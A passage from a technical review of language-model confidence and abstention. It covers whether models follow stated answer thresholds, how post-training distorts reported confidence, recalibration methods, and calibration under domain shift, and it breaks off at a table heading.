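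Moon also followed individual questions across five thresholds. A model with fixed confidence in its answer might answer at a low threshold and decline at a high one, but it should never do the reverse. Without the added line, the checkpoints broke this pattern on 13.5% of questions on average, and the final version of OLMo 3 did so on 40%. Random variation could explain some of these reversals, and the stated threshold might change the model's confidence.

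With the line in place, reversals were rare, and the flat abstention rate could reflect a consistent but uninformative belief. At t = 0.5, the final OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions, and it got 32% of those 483 right when the prompt forbade abstaining. A model that gave each a probability of about 0.3 would be right to decline them all, but like score A, it would miss the answers worth giving.

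The measured abstention rate depends on how abstentions are counted. A language model graded the replies and treated any reply that didn't attempt an answer as an abstention. At t = 0.75, without the added line, 12.7% of replies declared an abstention in their first sentence, and another 7.7% avoided answering without saying so at the start. For OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, nearly all abstentions were of the second kind, so a program that searched first sentences for phrases such as "I don't know" found almost none.

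### Supplying the probability

A model might ignore the threshold because it has no usable confidence estimate to compare with it. Moon tested this by supplying the estimate. In the prompt, Moon showed the model a question and its own earlier answer, told it that the answer was correct with probability c, gave it the rule for t, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain.

If c is 70%, the model should answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9. If c is 95%, it should answer at both. Moon measured how much the probability of answering fell between the two thresholds in cases where the model should switch to abstaining, then subtracted the fall in cases where it should not. A model that follows the rule strictly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. A model that responds gradually, but with its turning points in the right places, might score about 0.2.

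The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037, and the final OLMo 3 scored highest, at 0.093. As the stated threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the probability at which that model was equally likely to answer or abstain rose only from 0.55 to 0.68. For Tulu 3, this probability fell as the threshold rose.

Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave about as much weight to their own estimate of whether the answer was right as to the stated probability, so for them the test can't separate a failure to rely on that probability from a failure to apply the threshold. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the stated probability, so its weak response is better evidence that it doesn't apply the threshold.

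Some models could do the comparison in the abstract. When Moon removed the question and answer and described only a quiz with a candidate answer, the average score rose to 0.182, and Tulu 3's checkpoints reached 0.30 to 0.51. Two other open models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 even with their own answers in the prompt. But when these two had to decide whether to answer, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

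### Raising the penalty

Moon's models are small, but larger ones have shown a similar weakness. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, researchers at the University of Southern California tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The prompt set a score of 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining, and a penalty for errors that ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure.

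The models answered almost everything at every penalty. Their verbal confidence hardly changed either, so the penalty did not distort what they reported. The results were nearly the same with a second prompt that told the models to use their confidence to decide and to abstain if they were not confident enough. This suggests that they did not answer so often just because the first prompt asked for their "best answer" and left them to work out the break-even threshold.

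The researchers then calculated what each model's payoff would have been if a program had withheld every answer whose verbal confidence was below the break-even threshold. The table shows results for penalties of 10 or more on two difficult tests, Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). Payoffs are divided by 1 plus the penalty so that they can be averaged across penalties. Always abstaining gives a payoff of 0.

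| Model | Humanity's Last Exam, model decides | Humanity's Last Exam, program decides | GPQA, model decides | GPQA, program decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | −0.063 | +0.007 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 | −0.181 | +0.007 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | −0.610 | −0.033 | −0.107 | +0.002 |

The program did far better than the models, but at these penalties most of its advantage came from refusing more often. Refusing every question would have done better than the program on Humanity's Last Exam and almost as well on GPQA. The confidence scores were more useful at lower penalties. Averaged over all penalties on GPQA, the program raised GPT-5-mini's payoff from 0.252 to 0.320, whereas refusing every question gives zero.

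### Rewarding abstention instead

A prompt can also change the stakes by awarding points for abstaining. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 14,267 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. A correct answer earned 1 point and an error lost 1. If abstaining earns g points, the break-even probability is (1 + g)/2, as with TruthRL's rewards.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even probability | Coverage |
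|---|---|---|
| none stated | 0.5 | 84.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 68.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 68.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 68.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 64.8% |

Mentioning a reward reduced coverage by 16 points, while quadrupling the reward reduced coverage by only 4 more points. This fits Moon's results, in which stating a rule in the prompt mattered much more than the number in the rule.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0.4. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100 then raises the probability of being right above which a model should answer from 0.7 to 0.994. Yet GPT-5 mini abstained on 47% of the questions it would have got wrong at the higher penalty, compared with 48% at the lower one. When Zong and colleagues instead offered 40 points for abstaining, abstaining always scored higher than answering. The model became much more cautious but still answered 68% of the questions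 it would have got right.

The researchers asked GPT-5 mini for a best guess after every abstention to find out what it would have answered. Counting these guesses as answers, the model abstained on 25% of the questions it got wrong and 4% of those it got right when there was no reward for abstaining. With a reward of 0.4, these figures rose to 48% and 10%. The model therefore has some ability to recognise its errors, though it makes little use of the size of the payoffs.

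Moral advice had a larger effect than changing the size of the reward. Zong and colleagues added five principles to the prompt, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. With the payoffs unchanged, coverage fell from 68.9% to 56.4%, and the error rate among the released answers fell from 41.8% to 35.5%. Releasing the same share of answers, but choosing those with the highest verbal confidence under a simpler prompt, gave a lower error rate of 32.3%. For Llama 3 8B, however, the full prompt had the lower error rate, at 51.5% compared with 57.1% for the confidence threshold.

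### When "Unknown" is one of the options

A prompt can make a model abstain without mentioning stakes. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on logic problems that asked whether a conclusion was true or false. Every conclusion was one or the other. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it for 34.5% of the problems, and average accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Cerulean", changed the rate by at most 6.2 points. In one model's written explanation, "Cerulean" was a placeholder for uncertainty.

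Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option and gave the models the declined problems again. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that the option makes models decline problems they can solve.

But the models had answered 79% of all the problems correctly, so the ones they declined were harder than average. The published averages imply that about 91% of the answers they still gave were correct. Whether they declined too often depends on how heavily errors are penalized, which the prompt did not state. Under Chow's scoring, the option to decline would have lowered the mean payoff from 0.59 to 0.54 at t = 0.5 but raised it from 0.17 to 0.42 at t = 0.75.

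The models may also have chosen "Unknown" as an answer rather than as a refusal. In both collections of problems, it is the correct answer when the premises don't settle the conclusion, and the models chose it far more often on those problems. When asked why they had chosen it, they cited the problem rather than their own ability in at least 94.6% of cases. Many of these replies may therefore be mistakes in logic rather than admissions of ignorance. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, adding "Unknown" as an option changed accuracy by at most 4.2 points.

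### The evidence that models do respond

The best evidence that models do adjust comes from Kalai and colleagues' case study, in which all four leading models abstained more as the stated confidence threshold rose. The models that Kumaran and colleagues tested also responded to a threshold given in their instructions. In both experiments the prompt stated the threshold directly, which may be easier to follow than a penalty that the model has to convert into a threshold.

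The four models still did not adjust enough to gain points on average by answering at t = 0.75 or 0.9. In the figures that Moon reproduces from the case study, Gemini 3 Pro nearly broke even at 0.75, with a mean payoff of −0.05, but had the largest loss of the four at 0.9, −1.50. It did not become strict enough about when to answer to offset the tripling of the penalty from 3 points to 9.

Larger models may follow thresholds better. Moon found that in three model families, the larger version responded more to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability. But a model can score well without following the rule. Without the added line, OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters scored +0.33 per question at t = 0.75, although its abstention rate was 40% at t = 0.5 and 37% at t = 0.9. Its abstention rate happened to suit the threshold of 0.75, and it chose well which questions to answer.

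None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may respond differently. To show that these models follow a threshold, an evaluation would have to report how many questions they decline, and which ones, as the threshold changes.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

If models don't follow the threshold, a program can apply it for them. Moon had each of the 12 checkpoints answer every question, then asked the same checkpoint in a new conversation whether the answer was correct. Isotonic regression converted the probability the checkpoint gave to "True" into an estimated chance of being right, and a program released the answer if that estimate exceeded the threshold t. Moon fitted the regression on four-fifths of the test questions and applied it to the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth. The table compares this external threshold with the prompt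 line that asks for an answer or "I abstain", using the payoffs in Chow's rule.

| Threshold t | Coverage, prompt line | Coverage, external threshold | Accuracy of released answers, prompt line | Accuracy of released answers, external threshold | Mean payoff, prompt line | Mean payoff, external threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | +0.05 | +0.18 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | +0.03 | +0.05 |
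| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.05 | +0.01 |

The external threshold was clearly better at t = 0.5. At 0.75 the difference was within the margin of error, and at 0.9 neither method scored much higher than always abstaining.

The gain at 0.5 came mainly from answering more questions. When Moon released the same number of answers with each method, the answers chosen by the probability of "True" were only 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate, again within the margin of error. So with the prompt line, the models chose fairly good answers to release but released about the same small share whatever the threshold.

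The external threshold also depends on having labels from questions similar to the ones being answered. Moon fitted the map on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, where it overestimated the models' chances of being right. At t = 0.75, the threshold released 29% of the answers, of which only about 52% were correct, for a mean payoff of −0.26. The prompt line, which needs no labels, had a mean payoff of +0.02. At t = 0.5, there was no clear difference between the two methods. A map fitted on PopQA was too cautious on TriviaQA, but it still beat the prompt line by 0.21 points per question at t = 0.5.

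Even on familiar questions, a recalibration map fitted on too few labelled answers can lose points. For the final OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, a map fitted on 100 labelled answers lost an average of 0.04 points per question, while one fitted on 200 gained 0.02 and one fitted on 2,540 gained 0.04. Using the raw probability without recalibration lost 0.89.

### Training a model to follow the stated threshold

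Moon also tried to teach the final OLMo 3 to follow thresholds in the prompt. Moon trained it to answer when the recalibrated probability of "True" exceeded the stated threshold and to say "I don't know" otherwise. One version was trained on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and a later version on 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table shows the share of questions answered, with the external threshold for comparison.

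| Stated threshold | Trained on two thresholds | Trained on four thresholds | External threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 19% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The version trained on two thresholds answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, which is inconsistent because lowering the threshold should never reduce the number of answers. Its training data may explain part of the failure, since answering was the target in only 3.3% of the examples at 0.9. The version trained on four thresholds answered steadily fewer questions as the threshold rose. It scored higher than it would have by always abstaining at the unseen thresholds 0.4 and 0.6, but not at 0.75. It also failed the test Moon had set in advance, which required its decisions at each unseen threshold to match the external rule for that threshold better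 than the rules for neighbouring thresholds.

The learned behavior was also fragile. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised coverage at t = 0.75 from 1% to about 93% in the version trained on two thresholds, and from about 5% to 93% in the other version.

OLMo 3 had also learned little about its own knowledge. Moon trained another copy using labels that described which questions a different model could answer, and that copy was about as good as the original at choosing which questions to decline. This suggests that OLMo 3 had learned which questions are generally hard.

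The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. After training only on t = 0.5 and t = 0.9, the model averaged +0.088 points per question at t = 0.75, compared with −0.054 before training. In about 29% of its training examples at t = 0.9, the target was to answer, so it had more examples of answering to learn from at that strict setting. Labels based on its own answers also worked better than labels based on another model's answers, which suggests it has some self-knowledge. The result comes from a single training run and 500 test questions.

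## Does training distort a model's reported confidence or destroy the information behind it?

Developers turn a base model into a chatbot through *post-training*. They usually begin with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers, and then reward some responses over others, using human preferences or automatic checks. Post-training often leaves models overconfident. This may be because it distorts their reported confidence but still leaves correct answers ranked above wrong ones, or because it removes the information that separated them.

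ECE cannot distinguish distorted confidence from lost information. Suppose a base model has score B from the example of 1,000 questions, and post-training leaves its answers unchanged. Training that only distorts the numbers might turn B into score C, while training that removes the information might give every answer a confidence of 0.95.

| | Base model (score B) | Numbers distorted (score C) | Information lost (0.95 for all) |
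|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.295 | 0.35 |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| Mean payoff at t = 0.75 | +0.30 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Mean payoff after recalibration | +0.30 | +0.30 | 0 |

Recalibration fully repairs the distorted score, but it only turns the constant 0.95 into the constant 0.6 of score A, which still can't separate right answers from wrong ones. In that case, a developer would need to retrain the model or find another signal. AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, is therefore the more useful test of whether information was lost. However, training usually changes the answers as well as the confidence. If training corrects the errors that were easiest to spot, AUROC can fall even though the model has lost no information.

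### Calibration before and after post-training

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large base models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options by letter. Calibration looked very poor in a version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. They described this as a quick experiment and warned that heavier reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot fix.

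OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the other early source that researchers cite for worse calibration after post-training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measured the sharpening in newer open models by the preferred option's lead over the runner-up, in log probability. Post-training multiplied this lead by between two and twenty, while accuracy on most of the tests changed by only a few percentage points.

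A single temperature can correct the model's calibration, which suggests that training distorts confidence rather than destroying the information behind it. This doesn't settle the question, because score A also has a perfect calibration curve. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the size of the shift varies after RLHF, so they fitted a small model that predicts a separate temperature for each token.

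### What each objective rewards

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trace the overconfidence to the training objectives. Take a group of questions that look alike to the model, where answer X is right 60% of the time and answer Y is right 40% of the time. Let q be the probability the model gives to X. Supervised fine-tuning minimises log loss, which averages

−0.6 × ln(q) − 0.4 × ln(1 − q)

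and is lowest at q = 0.6. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so imitation pulls the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training data. A reward of 1 for each correct answer averages

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest at q = 1. The model gains by always answering X, however small X's lead is.

The KL penalty for departing from the original model limits this only slightly. If the penalty has weight β, the best policy raises the original model's log odds of X over Y by X's lead in expected reward divided by β. Xie and colleagues set β to 0.001, so a lead of 0.2 would raise the log odds by 200. Training stops long before they rise that far, but it pushes them in that direction.

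If this argument is right, training distorts confidence more than it destroys the information behind it. If X is right 90% of the time in another group of questions, its lead there is 0.8 and the push is four times as strong. X's probability should still be higher in the second group than in the first, even if both round to 1.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Let m be the amount by which training has raised the log odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. The loss is

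−ln(1 / (1 + exp(−βm)))

The loss keeps falling as m grows, so training keeps pushing the gap wider. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a theorem about overconfidence. It holds for a pair with only one recorded preference. If raters split 70 to 30, the loss is lowest at βm = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. But at β = 0.05, the value Xie and colleagues used for DPO, this still puts m at about 17, enough to turn even odds into near certainty.

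*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) makes a similar argument from proper losses and compares three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one also trained with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated.

### Three ways of training one model

Xie and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-4B on the same seven tasks, one with supervised fine-tuning, one with GRPO using a correctness reward, and one with DPO. For tasks with fixed labels, they measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen label. For mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". The table gives averages over the seven tasks.

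| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO degraded the model's confidence. Their averages don't support this for GRPO, which left the AUROC almost unchanged and lowered the ECE. DPO also lowered the ECE, but it reduced the AUROC by 0.021. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which brings accuracy closer to an overconfident score even if the score stays the same. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows the effect of more of it, not the effect of the first round.

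The more detailed results clearly show distortion. Xie and colleagues sorted the starting model's answers to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, into ten equal groups by confidence. Average confidence rounds to 1.000 in nine of the groups, yet accuracy rises from 64.5% in the least confident of those nine to 99.7% in the most confident. The differences after the third decimal place still rank the answers well. Rounding hides them from users, but a recalibration map fitted to the log odds could use them.

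The same bunching makes thresholds hard to use. In another test, a system looked up documents whenever the model's confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup from 25% to only 31% for the starting model, but from 2% to 84% after supervised fine-tuning. When both models looked up documents for about a fifth of the questions, accuracy rose by similar amounts, 7.9 and 8.3 percentage points.

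Supervised fine-tuning improved the ranking of answers by confidence as well as the scale, since no order-preserving map could have raised the AUROC to 0.879. Its training data included answers to mathematics and trivia questions labelled right or wrong, so it taught error detection directly. GRPO and DPO used the same kind of labels with less success, which supports the argument about objectives. But the labels came from the same tasks as the test questions, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning on chat data may not help in the same way.

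### Confident errors and lost information

Huang and colleagues make the strongest case that training destroys the information behind a model's confidence. They compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions, using length-adjusted token probability as confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.018 to 0.262 after post-training. They also took another set of models built from the same base and counted the answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 at successive stages of training.

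| Stage | Confident and right, share of all questions | Confident and wrong, share of all questions | Error rate among confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.28% | 4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.16% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.83% | 13% |

Confident errors became nearly 14 times as common, and supervised fine-tuning alone quadrupled them. But the error rate among confident answers only tripled, because 28% of answers passed the same threshold, up from 7%. These counts don't show whether the ranking of answers by confidence got worse, which would require a comparison at matched coverage.

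They also found that semantic entropy ranked answers less well after post-training, with its AUROC falling from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in post-trained ones. When they resampled the confident errors, 68% came out the same every time. If this held generally, sampling would be almost useless for finding errors after post-training. But Zhang and colleagues found that semantic entropy picked out errors well in post-trained models of similar size, about as well as TruthRL did.

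The paper's tables also conflict on accuracy. One shows it falling after post-training in all five pairs, while another shows it rising on both sets of questions for four of them. The overall rise in overconfidence agrees with other studies, but the near-chance AUROC needs replication.

Huang and colleagues propose limiting how far DPO can widen the gap between two responses. After eight passes through the preference data, Mistral-7B made 1,559 confident errors with the limit and 2,409 without it. The limit also lowered ECE, but only from 0.391 to 0.332, so most of the distortion remained.

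### Before and after the reasoning

For a reasoning model, the answer can depend on when confidence is measured. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) compared confidence measured before, during and after reasoning. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics problems with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and *on-policy distillation*, in which the model writes its own reasoning and a stronger model supplies target probabilities for each token.

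The confidence score in these experiments measures how concentrated the model's next-token predictions are. It isn't a probability, so the experiments test ranking rather than calibration in the strict sense. The first column of results below shows how well confidence before reasoning predicted which problems the model would solve. The other two columns show the accuracy of a majority vote over many attempts at each problem, counting either all attempts or only the most confident tenth.

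| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Vote among all attempts | Vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The AUROC of 0.320 is far enough below 0.5 to carry information, although Li and colleagues read it as a weak ability to judge difficulty. Reversing the order gives 0.680, which is higher than any other value in the column. The AUROC was below 0.5 on all four benchmarks, and reversing it on the largest would give 0.745, about the same as the 0.734 for on-policy distillation. A developer with labelled problems could detect the reversal and correct it using Platt scaling with a negative slope.

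After the reasoning, the same reinforcement-learning model had the most useful confidence of the four. On one competition benchmark, its confidence was almost the same for right and wrong attempts at the start, but became higher for right ones once it had settled on an approach. With on-policy distillation, wrong attempts ended up with higher confidence than right ones. Averaging confidence over the whole text therefore mixes stretches where it helps with stretches where it misleads.

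The voting results compare attempts at the same problem, but a system that abstains has to compare different problems, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning would improve selective answering.

Confidence measured during reasoning was most useful in the model trained with supervised fine-tuning. Stopping its low-confidence attempts early, so that only 30% of the text remained, raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 18.8% to 26.9%.

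### Lost from the output or lost from the model

A model's stated confidence can be uninformative even when its activations contain information about how likely it is to answer correctly. Miao and Ungar fitted a probe to activations from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, taken before it began to answer. The probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the share of 50 attempts that the model got right. Removing the ten directions that best predicted verbal confidence left the probe with 72% to 96% of its explanatory power, depending on the layer. Since this was a base model, post-training cannot have caused the separation between its stated confidence and the information in its activations.

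They then used the probe to correct the stated confidence. An isotonic map turned the probe's output into a target for each question, and they steered the model's activations until its stated confidence came close to that target. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral-7B and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. Much of the improvement comes from the recalibrated probe, whose output a program could show to the user without any steering. The method also needs a separate run in which the model only rates its confidence, because steering the model while it solved the problem made its answers less accurate.

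Miao and Ungar suggest that overconfidence in post-trained models may also be a failure to report information the models still contain. They found that a steering direction from each base model still raised and lowered the stated confidence of its post-trained version. This shows that the mechanism for reporting confidence survived, but showing that the information about accuracy also survived would require comparing accuracy probes before and after post-training. Zhang and colleagues' experiments come closer to that comparison, since refitted probes still worked after accuracy training while some of the model's other signals weakened.

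Training can also change a model's wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model, which scores responses during RLHF, gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with an expression of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. Training on such scores discourages hedging, whatever the model's activations contain. Confident phrases remained more common than hedged ones even at the maximum sampling temperature, so recalibrating token probabilities would not be enough to correct the wording.

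### Matching the remedy to the loss

A developer can start by fitting an order-preserving map to labelled answers. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses Platt scaling this way to separate errors of scale from errors of ranking. The map changed AUROC by at most 0.003, so any improvement in the Brier score came almost entirely from correcting the scale.

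If the corrected score ranks answers well, it needs no further correction for similar questions. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four models after preference training. Temperatures fitted on the same kind of multiple-choice questions brought the models' ECEs to between 0.022 and 0.059. Moon also found that temperature scaling removed most of the rise in overconfidence after post-training.

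Correcting a model's confidence may not require labels if its base model is available. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses the base model's confidence to correct the post-trained model's. This cut the ECE on medical exam questions from 25.2% to 5.4% for a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

If the corrected score still ranks answers poorly, the developer can fit a probe to the model's activations. More temperature scaling would not change the risk-coverage curve, as *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) confirms for the verbal confidence of a model trained with a correctness reward. If the probe ranks answers much better, the information is still in the activations but is lost in the output. The developer can then use the probe's score directly or train the model to report the information,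 either with correctness labels, as in Xie and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning, or with a reward such as RLCR.

A probe that also fails is weaker evidence, because it may have been trained on too few labels or the information may not lie along a single direction. Fitting the same kind of probe to the base model can help explain the failure. If that probe succeeds on the same answers, post-training has probably removed the information or made it harder to read, and the base model could serve as an outside scorer. If it fails too, the model may never have had the information, and the score will have to be based on other evidence, such as retrieved documents or a second model.

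## Does confidence track error rates when the questions change?

A recalibrated score matches the error rate on the questions a developer used to fit it. If users ask different questions, the score can be wrong even when the model answers each kind of question as well as before.

In the earlier example, a confidence of 0.8 was perfectly calibrated for 300 answers, 200 to easy questions (95% right) and 100 to hard ones (50% right). If the next 300 questions are 100 easy ones and 200 hard ones, the model gets 95 + 100 = 195 right, or 65%. At t = 0.75, releasing all the answers loses 0.40 points per question instead of earning 0.20.

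The model is the same, and every answer still has a confidence of 0.8, so calibration depends on the set of questions as well as the model. With these two types of question, accuracy at a confidence of 0.8 can range from 50% to 95%, depending on the mix.

### Variation hidden within a score

The score of 0.8 is right on average but wrong for every single answer. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies a measure of this hidden variation, *grouping loss*, to language models. It is the loss from giving many answers the same confidence when their true chances of being right differ. For squared error, it equals the average of (Q − C)², where Q is an answer's own chance of being right and C is the share of correct answers among all those with the same score. In the original mix, this is

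(2/3) × (0.95 − 0.80)² + (1/3) × (0.50 − 0.80)² = 0.045

The Brier score is the sum of the calibration loss, the grouping loss and a remainder that would persist even if each answer's confidence score equaled Q, its true probability of being correct.

| | Twice as many easy questions | Twice as many hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a score of 0.8 | 80% | 65% |
| Calibration part | 0 | 0.0225 |
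| Grouping loss | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Remainder | 0.115 | 0.1825 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.25 |

A developer who checked only the ECE before the change would have had no warning, even though the grouping loss was already present. If the score had been 0.95 for the easy type and 0.5 for the hard one, the grouping loss would have been zero, and no change in the mix of the two could have made the score miscalibrated. It could still have become miscalibrated if a third type of question appeared or the model got worse at one of the two.

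Grouping loss is hard to measure because researchers can observe whether an answer was right, but not its chance of being right. They can set a lower bound on the loss by comparing error rates in subgroups of answers with the same score. *Beyond calibration* (2022) notes that a high bound is a reason to reject a model, but a low bound may only mean that the subgroups didn't separate answers with different error rates. The paper found that, even after recalibration, image and text models had large differences in error rate among answers with the same score. For ConvNeXt, an image classifier, the grouping loss was larger than the calibration loss.

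### Ranking can fail while calibration holds

Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that calibration gets worse under distribution shift, and Kamath, Jia and Liang showed in 2020 that a question-answering model's top probability becomes unreliable outside its training domain. This account of both results comes from *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose own experiment shows that calibration and ranking need not fail together.

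Zheng and colleagues trained two models on about 1,000 sentences from US financial filings to find the names of people, organisations and places. One was BERT, an older model that labels each word, and the other was Qwen2.5-0.5B, which writes out a list of names. The researchers tested both on filings, financial news and general tweets. The table shows each confidence score's calibration error and how well the score separated correct names from wrong ones.

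| Score | AUROC, filings | AUROC, news | AUROC, tweets | ECE, filings | ECE, news | ECE, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, top probability | 0.922 | 0.633 | 0.615 | 0.102 | 0.071 | 0.074 |
| Qwen, probability of the whole output | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 | 0.512 | 0.593 | 0.586 |
| Qwen, probability of the name only | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 | 0.362 | 0.407 | 0.370 |
| Qwen, agreement among five samples | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.682 | 0.116 | 0.120 | 0.100 |

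BERT's score was by far the best at ranking correct names above wrong ones on filings. It lost most of that ability on news and tweets, yet its ECE fell slightly. On news, only 39% of the names it found were correct, compared with 67% on filings. Average confidence can differ from accuracy by no more than the ECE, so BERT's average confidence must have dropped from at least 56% on filings to at most about 46% on news, roughly in line with its accuracy. A developer who monitored only the ECE would not have noticed that the ranking had become much worse.

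The best confidence score for Qwen also depended on the domain. The probability of the whole output was the best score on filings, but on tweets it was worse than the other two scores in the table. Qwen writes its list in a fixed format, and the brackets and field names have a probability near 1 whatever the text is about. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these near-certain tokens hide the model's uncertainty about the names it lists.

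Agreement among samples had a low ECE in all three domains, but this average hid a drop in accuracy at the highest confidence levels on news and tweets. In those domains, accuracy stopped rising with agreement and then fell in the highest-confidence group, whose answers a system would release first. Qwen tended to pick out prominent capitalised words as names in all five samples, so agreement measured how consistently it did this, not whether it was correct.

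Abstaining was much less useful after the domain changed. When Qwen answered only the 40% of filing sentences with the highest name probability, the share of sentences with an error fell from 34.3% to below 2%. On news, it fell from 58.8% to between 15% and 25% at low coverage. On tweets, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and none of the scores could be used to select a usefully large set of error-free sentences. These results come from very small models. The tweets also differ from the filings in topic, period, labelling and style, so the figures don't show which difference made abstaining less useful.

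### When every sample repeats the same error

Agreement among repeated answers can be misleading even on familiar questions. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked a DeepSeek model and Claude Sonnet 5 99 TriviaQA questions, then sampled three more answers to each. All three repeated the original error for four of DeepSeek's nine mistakes and two of Claude's eight. These numbers are too small to estimate a rate, but they show that a recent model can repeat the same error when resampled.

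Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, tested whether small disturbances expose confident errors by adding random noise to the inputs of three open models and measuring how far their internal states moved. Within the margin of error, the states moved no further on questions that GPT-4.1 mini had answered wrongly with high confidence than on those it had answered correctly with high confidence. The test is indirect because the errors came from a different model, but it doesn't support using sensitivity to noise as a substitute for labels.

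### Confidence training on mathematics, tested elsewhere

Training a model to report confidence might avoid these problems if the model learned to judge its own reasoning instead of relying on patterns in one dataset. RLCR only partly achieved this. Its ECE was 0.03 on HotpotQA but 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) tried to improve on RLCR by having the model state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. Training rewards the first for matching the share of several attempts at the question that succeed, and the second for matching whether the answer given is right.

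They trained a 7-billion-parameter and a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, then tested them on GPQA's science questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The table shows the results for the second confidence. The last column gives the Brier score a model would get if its confidence always equaled its accuracy on that dataset. This score works like score A.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
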